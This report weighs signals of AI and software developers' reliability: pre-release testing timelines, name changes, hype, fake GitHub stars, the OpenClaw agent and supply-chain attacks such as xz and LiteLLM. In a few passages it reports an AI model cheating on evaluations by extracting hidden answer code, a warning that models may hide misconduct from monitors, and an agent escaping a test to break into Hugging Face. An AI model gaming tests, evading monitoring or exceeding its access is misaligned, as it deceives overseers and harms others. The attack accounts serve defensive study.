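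The study did not adjust for a package's age, popularity or number of maintainers. It also left out flaws in the package's own code, where hurried work would do the most damage. As with the Scorecard results for npm, a long period without releases may be a useful sign of neglect. That is a reason to avoid a developer's abandoned software tools, but not to prefer a company that ships weekly over one that ships monthly.

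### When waiting protects the user

The advice to install new versions quickly has an important exception. Attackers sometimes steal a maintainer's account and publish a malicious version of a popular package. Automatic updates may install it within hours. People who wait may avoid it, because by then the registry (the public collection that distributes the packages) will probably have removed it.

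*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 such attacks that took place between 2018 and 2026. They involved 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours.

| Minimum age before installing | Malicious releases kept out |
|---|---|
| One day | 36 of 41 |
| Seven days | 40 of 41 |

These results are impressive for such a simple rule, but the sample includes only attacks that somebody discovered and documented. A malicious release that stayed hidden for months would defeat a seven-day wait. The rule also depends on scanners and other users continuing to examine new releases straight away. If everyone waited a week and nobody looked, the attack would start a week later.

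Waiting also leaves known flaws in place for longer, as *YUL* (2026) points out. Users should normally install an update at once if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Delaying every update therefore lowers the risk of installing malware but raises the risk from unpatched flaws. Tassio (2026) used records of how long malware on npm went undetected to recommend a minimum age of eight days, and expected the delay to do developers little harm.

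Programmers are slowly starting to adopt such rules. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies, gained a waiting period in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of a sample of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had tried the feature by the end of April 2026, usually with a wait of seven days. Since version 11, pnpm, which installs npm packages, has waited one day by default, but it still installs a newer release if no older one fits.

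How quickly customers adopt releases can matter as much as how quickly the developer ships them. A software supplier may publish updates daily while its customers install them weekly, except for urgent fixes. Customers of an AI developer can similarly try a new model on unimportant work first, as long as the developer keeps the old one available.

### Models with new abilities

Software studies treat a release as new code that may contain mistakes. A new AI model can be dangerous even if its code works perfectly, because it may be able to do something earlier models couldn't, such as break into a well-defended network. People who want to misuse that ability can ask the model for help on the day of release without first studying how it works, so the learning curve that may have protected Firefox users would give little protection here.

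The number of releases is a poor measure of this danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. A developer that releases five models like these in a year may create less new risk than one that releases a single, much more capable model.

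The interval between releases is also a poor measure of how much testing came before each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had only three working days with the new model. A company that prepared several releases at once, as Mozilla did, could also release a model every month and test each for three months.

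### How long outsiders had to test

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that developers and testers have published. An AI model did much of the research and the compiler spot-checked it. The table gives the main entries for 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
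| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute | Access from 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
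| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of severe risk and most testing methods. In the table, only GPT-5's testers had access for that long, so outsiders often had to work very quickly. But the table can't be used to rank the companies, because the testers examined different dangers and many testing periods are unpublished. It also leaves out the developers' own tests, which may have lasted much longer.

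*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers who are short of time are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, because they have less chance to design tests for the particular model, correct faults in those tests and run them again. Twelve days before Claude Opus 4.6 launched, the testing organisation Apollo Research received a first version of the model. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

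It is harder to establish whether testing periods have shrunk. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who called this reckless, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3. However, METR said it had three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's document on GPT-4 records that the company began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch, but not how long each of them had access. Testing time probably did fall, but the contrast between six months and a few days may compare the testers who had the longest access to GPT-4 with those who had the shortest access to the newer models.

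Some testing continues after a model is released. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its outside testers worked from early March until late June. Tests run after the launch could improve safeguards but couldn't inform the decision to launch. A safety report that appears after its model is harder to interpret, because the tests may have finished before launch and only the writing been late.

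No published study appears to have compared testing time with later failures across AI models. A simple comparison could mislead, because a careful developer will probably spend longest testing the models it considers most dangerous. Those models might still cause more harm than others, which would make longer testing seem to predict harm.

### What the testers could see

Testing time is of limited use to outsiders without enough access to the model. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders can often only send a model questions and read its answers. OpenAI reports giving some testers more access, including to versions with fewer safeguards and to the model's written reasoning.

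METR (2026) had both when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but still could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR also warned that future models might learn to hide misconduct from monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

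In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to test its models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but in November *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Outsiders should therefore wait to see what access testers receive before counting the announcement in OpenAI's favour.

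Governments can also change release dates, which makes the dates weaker evidence of a company's culture. In June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, which McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, attributed to a request from the US government. When OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September, the White House had reportedly asked them not to give the UK institute access until US authorities had tested the models themselves. Neither company had confirmed this, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Someone unaware of these reported requests might have praised OpenAI for caution in June and criticised both companies for avoiding scrutiny in September, though in both cases the companies may have been doing what the government asked.

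### Risks before the release date

Even thorough testing before a public release may come too late, because employees and automated agents can use a model inside the company for months beforehand. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so delaying the public launch would not have prevented the break-in. For the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its public release (progress report, 2026).

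annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a compulsory wait before internal use. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies.

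Waiting ten days before releasing a model resembles the practice of not installing a software package until it reaches a minimum age. But a new package is already public while cautious users wait, so strangers and automated scanners can inspect it. Only the developer and the people it admits can examine an unreleased model, so the ten days would achieve little unless the developer used them for testing and was prepared to act on the results.

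## Name changes and hype

Unlike a release date, a new name in itself has no connection with how much testing a developer did. People often suspect that a renamed company has something to hide, but whether they are right depends on the reason for the change. The owner of a similar trademark may have demanded it, the company may have merged or moved into a different business, or it may want people to forget its past. For example, GMAC Bank became Ally Bank after the financial crisis because of bad feeling towards its parent company, according to McDevitt (2011), in *“A” Business by Any Other Name*. A name change should predict trouble only when the company is trying to shed a bad reputation, because only then does poor conduct help to explain the change.

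### Renaming to escape a reputation

The economist Ryan McDevitt tested this idea on residential plumbing firms, whose customers seldom know much about them. In *Names and Reputations* (2011), firms with complaint records one standard deviation above the mean were 133% more likely to change their names. If that is relative to a firm with an average record, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. If 10% of firms had such a bad record and the rest were average, learning that a firm had changed its name would raise the chance that it was one of the bad ones from 10% to about 21%.

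However, those complaints came before the new name. The name change is therefore evidence about the firm's past, and it predicts further complaints only if the firm keeps working the same way. A customer who can look up complaints under the old name learns little more from the name change.

Companies rarely admit that they want to escape their reputation, but the kind of name change can give outsiders a clue. Wu (2010) found in *What's in a name?* that companies tend to adopt a radically different name to distance themselves from a poor reputation, whereas they usually add or drop a product from the name when their business broadens or narrows. Significant organisational upheaval followed most kinds of name change but not the radical kind, so a company that replaces its whole name may be changing little else.

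*Reputational damage and name changes* (2022), a study of American financial firms, found that firms changed their names to distance themselves from misconduct. Investors seem to recognize this motive, since the study also found that they reacted badly when a firm with a history of misconduct announced a new name.

A company may change its name to escape a bad reputation it doesn't deserve. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, anything German became unpopular, and most American banks with German names changed them. *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* (Mitchener, Jaremski and Rieder, 2026) points out that the hostility had nothing to do with how sound the banks were. The few that kept their names lost deposits and market share. Banks that chose a new name with no ethnic association avoided 75% to 85% of the damage, and those that chose a patriotic one avoided all of it.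 A depositor who took a new name as a sign that a bank was unsound would have been wrong. The success of these name changes also suggests that a company that deserves its bad reputation has good reason to try one.

### Plumbers, dot-coms and what their names revealed

A firm's choice of name, as opposed to a change of name, can be informative. McDevitt studied 2,293 plumbing firms in Illinois, some of which had names like A-AAAA Sewer & Drains that put them at the top of the Yellow Pages, a printed business directory. Over three years, the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, received more than five times as many complaints about firms whose names began with an "A" or a number as about other firms. Most of that difference came from firms that also traded under several names.

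| Names the firm used | Firms | Average complaints |
|---|---|---|
| One, not starting with "A" or a number | 1,858 | 0.18 |
| One, starting with "A" or a number | 207 | 0.30 |
| Several, none starting with "A" or a number | 140 | 1.16 |
| Several, at least one starting with "A" or a number | 88 | 3.80 |

The 88 firms in the last row made up less than 4% of all the firms but received about 37% of the complaints. They were larger than average. Even after adjusting for number of employees, advertising, age and location, though, McDevitt found that using several names was associated with about 4.6 times as many complaints, and an "A" name with twice as many.

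The explanation resembles Spence's account of education. People with a burst pipe call the first plumber in the book, while a landlord with many buildings searches for a good one and keeps hiring him. A poor plumber loses little by choosing a name that attracts only hurried customers, since the landlord would not have hired him twice, but a good plumber would lose valuable repeat business. Restaurants with "A" names had no worse ratings than others. Hospitals and banks don't choose an AI supplier from the top of an alphabetical list, so there is no reason to expect the pattern among AI developers either.

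In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied companies that changed to Internet-related names, such as those ending in ".com", during the dot-com boom. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than would normally be expected, and the gain did not fade afterwards. It was similar regardless of how much the company had to do with the Internet, so investors were apparently paying for the association itself.

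These studies measured bank deposits, share prices, company performance and complaints about plumbing. None measured security incidents or safety failures. They support the idea that some companies change their names to hide a bad record or benefit from hype, but they don't show how often a renamed AI developer later suffers a breach.

### Three names in a week

OpenClaw is the case people are most likely to cite against that caution. It is an open-source AI agent that users install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. An Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, began it as a weekend project in November 2025 and named it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, though most people knew it as Clawdbot. In January 2026 it became hugely popular, and Anthropic asked him to change the name.

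Steinberger had no complaint about how Anthropic handled the request. Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* quotes him as saying that the company sent an employee rather than its lawyers. According to *Clawdbot, Moltbot, OpenClaw?*, he announced the name Moltbot at 3:38 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 January, after brainstorming with users on the chat service Discord. He found that name awkward and, by choice, replaced it with OpenClaw on 30 January. Lyall reports in *Goodbye Moltbot* that this time Steinberger first had the trademarks checked and asked OpenAI whether it objected.

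When the project was first renamed, someone promoting cryptocurrency took over its old X handle, @clawdbot. In the panic, Steinberger made a mistake while renaming his own GitHub account, and scammers seized that username too, as It's FOSS reported. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that he also lost the first X account he set up under the new name, but that the GitHub problem was soon resolved.

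Worse problems followed. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that appeared on OpenClaw's GitHub page between 31 January and 15 May, or nearly six a day. *ASTELD* (2026), which surveys the project's security, gives a much lower figure of more than 100 advisories and more than ten CVEs in the five months after OpenClaw became popular. It explains that trackers use different counting rules. The 602 figure is the better count of published advisories because it comes directly from GitHub's records. Neither figure measures how many users were harmed by attackers.

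The counts of exposed installations are less reliable. *ASTELD* says that about 500,000 installations of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet, that more than 30,000 had serious security risks and that more than 15,000 were open to direct attack. It takes these numbers from other reports, not from a scan of its own. Even if they are right, they don't show how many installations were actually broken into.

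Attackers also published malicious "skills", add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions for the agent. Users share skills on a public registry, ClawHub. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) mentions 335 malicious skills and a registry of more than 5,700. It takes the first number from "existing records" and doesn't say whether both numbers are from the same date, so they don't give a reliable rate of malicious skills.

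### What the renames had to do with it

| Harm | Link to the renames | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts | Caused by the first rename | Scammers took names that changed hands in the rush |
| Flaws in the code | Coincidence | Contributors wrote the flaws into the program, which would have worked the same way under any name |
| Exposed installations | Coincidence | Users connected a program with broad permissions to the internet |
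| Malicious skills | Coincidence | The registry let strangers publish with little vetting |

The project had three names in a week, which may have made it easier for impostors to fool people. But the malicious skills spread through the project's own registry and did not depend on confusion about its name.

Someone who distrusted OpenClaw on 30 January because it kept changing its name would have been right to expect trouble, but for a poor reason. If Steinberger had chosen the name OpenClaw in November, the project would have had the same flaws without any renames. The trademark request may still have been a weak predictor of trouble, because companies are more likely to notice a similar name on a popular project, and popular projects attract attackers. But anyone could see OpenClaw's popularity directly, so the request added no information.

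Much better warnings were available that week. Steinberger said that the project was "all vibe-coded", meaning that he had built it largely by telling an AI model what he wanted. He doubted that any company would touch it because "we just haven't solved some things". His admission deserved extra weight because it went against his own interest. Protos noted that the security firm SlowMist was already warning of a widespread risk.

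Outsiders can learn slightly more from how he carried out the first rename than from the rename itself. A careful organisation would have secured the new accounts before giving up the old ones. That is hard to expect of one man working at five in the morning, but the same mistake at a company with a security department would be a reason to ask how it handles passwords and other credentials. The second rename was better prepared. OpenClaw's announcement also listed 34 changes to strengthen the code's security, though the number of changes doesn't show how much risk remained.

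### OpenClaw's security since January

By the summer, the registry had automated checks on almost everything in it, but the checks were not very good. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) recorded 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, a net increase of about 350 a day. Three scanners had each produced a usable result for at least 97% of the June listings. Among the skills on which all three gave a clear verdict, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

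Most flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". To find out which were justified, two people examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which deserved human review. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of those, and the other two caught 22% and 25%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved review, so a clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

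An earlier analysis of 67,453 submissions found a similar pattern. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one of the three scanners, and fewer than 1% by all three.

Few people seem to be reviewing the skills. In June, 78% of listings had no stars or comments, while 85% of those the researchers could read contained text suggesting that the skill used a privileged ability, such as running commands or reaching the network. Many legitimate skills need such abilities, so these skills need checking but are not necessarily malicious. Outsiders also lost some of the evidence during Xiong and Zhang's study, when the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped showing the text of comments.

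Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether OpenClaw was safer in July than in January. The scanning and the hundreds of published advisories show that people were looking for problems and disclosing them, which a careless project might not have done, but they also show that there were many problems to find. Changes to the main code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June, which could mean that the project was calmer or that it was losing the people who repair it.

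### Hype and how to measure it

Hype is publicity that claims more than anyone has shown. A product that does what its makers promise is not hyped in this sense, however popular it is. Identifying hype requires comparing claims with evidence, which is laborious, so researchers and journalists tend to use proxies such as GitHub stars, downloads, press coverage, advertising or a rising share price. Most of these measure how much attention a product gets, not whether it deserves it.

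Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on 15 February that OpenClaw had gained 196,000 stars and 600 contributors in less than three months. AI.com, a company trading on OpenClaw's name, was a clearer case of hype. Its founder had paid $70 million for the web address, and the company advertised during the Super Bowl and described its product as the first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw. At the time, visitors could only reserve a username. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, a product that exists only in its advertising. An unproven promise of security is more worrying than enthusiasm about what a product can do, because customers may take fewer precautions if they believe it.

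### Fake stars

GitHub users give a project a star to show approval or to find the page again. Many programmers and investors treat the number of stars as a sign of quality, which has created a market for fake stars. Sellers offer them in batches, often of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for two patterns to find fake stars. One was accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of one another. The study then kept only projects that had more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, where those fakes made up more than half of that month's stars, and where suspected fakes were more than a tenth of the project's total stars. This filter protects innocent projects, since fake accounts also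 star famous ones to look normal.

Researchers found six million suspected fake stars on GitHub between July 2019 and December 2024, just under 2% of all stars in that period. They also identified 18,617 projects that had probably run a fake-star campaign. The practice surged in 2024. That July, one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

By the time of the study, 90% of these projects no longer existed on GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. They typically had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most of them delivered malware. AI projects made up about 17% of those that remained, the largest group after spam and phishing.

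A detected campaign is therefore a strong warning about an unknown project, but it seldom helps in judging an established AI developer. Only 229 of the projects had published anything in the main software registries, where programmers normally get their packages. It is also easy to read too much into the signal. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flagged 27.7% of the stars of Langflow, a popular tool for building AI agents, as anomalous, mostly because they came from accounts created the same day. Somebody may have bought them, but a fashionable AI tool also brings newcomers to GitHub, and the highest spike was only 117 stars in an hour.

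Buying stars seems to be a poor investment. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the effect turned slightly negative. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) manipulated star counts in an experiment and found no impact on downloads.

### Popularity as evidence of quality

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 14,353 servers that give AI models access to outside tools and data. The correlation between a server's stars and the number of security weaknesses found in it was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test was whether real popularity is a good sign, as it might be because many users have had a chance to find faults and leave.

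That figure reflects two opposite effects. Popular servers tend to be larger, and larger programs have more weaknesses. But among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a serious weakness were only about a fifth as high for one with 1,000 stars as for one with no stars. Even so, stars, size, age, maintenance and licensing together explained only about 5% of the variation. A customer who chooses the more popular of two similar tools is probably making only a slightly better choice.

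What popularity indicates can also change within months. Across the whole OpenClaw registry in June, skills with more downloads were more likely to still be listed in July, but among skills from before 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to still be listed. A skill that stays listed isn't necessarily safe, but the reversal shows that building a trust score on data from a boom would be risky.

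### Why growth brings incidents

Repository studies have shown that popular projects have more known vulnerabilities partly because more people look for them. Fast growth also leads to more incidents, because more users are exposed even if the code is no worse.

Attackers' interest can make the increase much steeper. Suppose that an attack costs $50,000 to develop, succeeds against 1% of installations and earns $100 from each. Against 10,000 installations it would earn $10,000, so a criminal seeking profit would not develop it. Against 500,000 it would earn $500,000. The number of break-ins therefore goes from zero to 5,000 without any change in the software. Each user is in more danger than before, so even a count of incidents per user would make the developer's work appear to have got worse.

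In McDevitt's study of plumbers, firms that advertised on Google received more than 13 times as many complaints as the others, but only about three times as many per employee. Most of the gap in total complaints seems to have come from bigger firms doing more work, but the remaining gap suggests that heavy promotion did go with worse service in that trade.

Hype can therefore predict incidents without being evidence of carelessness. A hospital deciding whether to install OpenClaw in February 2026 had good reason to wait, because attackers were bound to take an interest in it however careful Steinberger was. But developers have some control over their exposure. A registry that can review 100 add-ons a day but accepts 350 has chosen to let 250 through without review. It could close submissions for a week, or list new add-ons only after a review. Outsiders can often see whether a fast-growing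 developer takes such steps, and this is better evidence of its priorities than its growth is.

Hype barely helps distinguish the largest AI developers from one another. They all receive enormous publicity, so the likelihood ratio must be close to 1. The number of users each developer has and what its agents have permission to do are better guides to exposure. Developers' specific security claims are also worth checking against published evidence, since a developer that promises more protection than it has shown gives its customers a reason to take risks.

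## Case histories of software supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. For example, an attacker plants malicious code in a widely used program, and thousands of organisations install it in an ordinary update. Studies of catalogued vulnerabilities reveal little about these attacks, because most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes. Case histories are more useful, since investigators usually work out how the attacker got in. An outsider can then ask whether anything visible beforehand pointed to the weakness the attacker used.

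The table covers eight well-documented attacks. The cultural signals in it are name changes, hype, a hostile tone, an unusual release pace and poor disclosure.

| Attack | Way in | Reach | Who noticed | Cultural signals beforehand | Weaknesses visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A volunteer gave a stranger control | About 2 million downloads a week | A programmer tracing an odd warning message | None known | One maintainer, who had lost interest |
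| SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders altered the build process | Up to 18,000 customers | A security firm investigating its own breach | None known | A company password on a public website |
| xz, 2024 | A false contributor deceived the maintainer | Test versions of several Linux systems | An engineer investigating slow logins | Hostile tone, from outsiders | One overworked maintainer |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Stolen credential | About 23,000 repositories | A security firm monitoring network traffic | None known | An unsafe build process in another project |
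| Nx, August 2025 | Unsafe build process | Over 4 million downloads a week | A user | None known | Public files showed the unsafe process |
| 18 npm libraries, September 2025 | Deceived maintainer | Over 2 billion downloads a week | A security firm's scanner | None known | One account could publish all 18 |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Unsafe build process, then stolen credentials | Over 1,000 organisations in the wider campaign | Users, in LiteLLM's case | None known | Public files showed Trivy's unsafe process |
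| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked key that nobody cancelled | About 49,000 downloads | An outside researcher | More frequent releases | The leaked key and the March attack |

Only two of the eight cases had a reported cultural signal, but "none known" is weak evidence that the other six had none. Investigators write about passwords and build scripts, and have little reason to record whether the victim's marketing was boastful.

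### How a stranger took over xz

Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a compression tool, since 2009. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, describe a project with a single maintainer and about ten active members on its chat channel. Yet nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, does not need xz, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded xz's code. Whoever controlled xz could therefore interfere with logins on many servers.

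In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. Pressure on Collin, the maintainer, began the next April. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reproduces messages in which "Jigar Kumar" complained that Tan's work was not being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's contributions. In June Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy but wrote that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work.

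By the end of June 2022 Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. Tan was adding code directly by December and published a first release the following March. Two days after that release, Tan became the recipient of xz bug reports from Google's automated testing service, by Tan's own arrangement. In June 2023 a "Hans Jansen" contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later used to attach itself. In February 2024 Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like ordinary test data. The instructions that activated it were in the package prepared for each release but not in the public repository. Such differences are common, so this one aroused no suspicion.

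The backdoor would have let anyone with the secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were using too much processing power. He traced the cause on 28 March, almost five weeks after the first malicious release. The attackers were short of time because developers of another Linux component were about to remove its connection to xz for unrelated reasons.

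Public hostility preceded the xz backdoor by nearly two years, so it could have served as a warning sign, but it wasn't part of the project's own culture. Collin was polite throughout and candid about his limits. The accounts that scolded him were probably part of the attack, as Neugebauer argued. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. An outsider who marked xz down for a hostile community would have been blaming Collin for the attackers' behaviour.

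The messages were also fairly mild. The timeline lists about six that pressed Collin between April and June 2022, and its excerpts contain no swearing, so an automated search for toxic comments might well have missed them. They worked because such complaints are normal. In 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that open source's tolerance of rudeness gives attackers an opening. She is probably right, but if the rudeness is common everywhere, nobody could have used it to single out xz for scrutiny.

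The same article describes a similar episode at F-Droid, an app store for Android phones. A newcomer demanded for months that the developers accept a new search feature, and unfamiliar accounts joined in. The code contained a serious vulnerability, which the developers caught in time. The newcomer then deleted their account. Hans-Christoph Steiner, one of the developers, suspected an attack but could not rule out sloppy programming by an impatient volunteer. Since even the people involved could not tell afterwards, an outsider reading the argument as it happened would have little chance of knowing whether it was an attack.

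Other visible signs were misleading. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that Kumar had complained about xz's slow release schedule. After the handover, xz seemed to have solved its problems. It had a second maintainer and better automated tests, and Przymus and Durieux found that Tan did most of the upkeep in 2023. Anyone who judged xz by its activity would have trusted it more in 2023 than in 2021, when it was much safer. Collin's public admission that he could not cope alone was a better warning, although thousands of volunteers could say the same.

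### A handover without hostility

A stranger had taken over event-stream, a small JavaScript package, in the same way in 2018, though without any bullying. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, so he handed over the publishing rights when the stranger offered to maintain it. The new owner soon made event-stream depend on another package, which later received code for stealing bitcoin from users of a particular digital wallet. About two months passed before a programmer looked into an unexpected warning message and found the code.

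Like xz, event-stream had a tired volunteer who could give a stranger control without anyone else's agreement, and an attacker didn't have to be hostile to exploit that.

### Stolen credentials and unsafe builds

In the other six cases, the attackers stole a credential or took over a build process, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release. None of them persuaded a maintainer to share control.

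Intruders at SolarWinds, which makes network management software, altered the company's build process to insert malicious code into the finished product, leaving the stored source code clean. Customers began receiving the compromised software in March 2020. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a theft from its own systems. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence and said the attackers had gone on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

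SolarWinds published a reassuring statement about its security. In 2023 the SEC sued the company, alleging that internal documents contradicted the statement. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025. If the allegation was right, this was the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which an organization's practice differs from its formal policy, and a customer who relied on the statement would have been misled.

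The tj-actions attack began with a weakness two projects away from the tool its victims used. Attackers first exploited an unsafe build process in a project connected to SpotBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. This gave them a maintainer's token, which lets anyone who holds it act as the account's owner. About three months later, they used the token to compromise another project and, through it, tj-actions, whose main tool reported which files a programmer had changed. The altered tool wrote users' passwords and keys into build logs, some of which were public. Users could have studied the habits of tj-actions' maintainers closely and still missed the weakness in the SpotBugs-related project.

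In August 2025 attackers got into Nx, a set of tools for building software, through an automated process that ran text supplied by strangers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns more generally that outsiders can sometimes trigger a project's automated processes and insert commands through something as ordinary as the title of a proposed change. Open-source projects normally publish the files that define these processes, so an expert could have found the flaw in Nx beforehand, though few customers would have known where to look.

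The following month an attacker sent an npm maintainer a convincing message that led him to a fake website, and took over his account. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker used the account to put code for stealing cryptocurrency into 18 popular libraries. The maintainer already used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but the fake website collected that too. A hardware key that works only on the genuine site would have been much harder to defeat. An outsider can rarely see which kind of two-factor authentication a maintainer uses.

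### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM gives programmers one way to send requests to AI models from many companies, and they typically install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Criminals compromised it in March and again in October 2026.

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that checks other software for vulnerabilities. In February a group called TeamPCP used a badly configured build process to steal one of Trivy's tokens. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Aqua Security, Trivy's owner, replaced its credentials but missed some. The group published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. That version stole a publishing token from LiteLLM, which used Trivy, and as a result LiteLLM also became a source of malware. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes this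 as a cycle in which each poisoned tool yields credentials for poisoning the next.

PyPI, which distributes LiteLLM, counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours 32 minutes before it blocked them. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a lower figure of 46,996, but it covers only 46 minutes. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since automated systems may install the same package many times. Customers' habits caused part of the damage. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

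Investigators estimate that the wider campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials. Australian police charged two men in August, and no court has yet convicted them.

LiteLLM improved its security after March but then made the same kind of mistake as Aqua. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's own account. On 27 May an employee accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

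The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and, on 21 October, redirected the release process to a copy of the project under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts the malicious release at about 11:40 UTC. An outside researcher reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that someone was trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, apparently to run AI models at the victims' expense.

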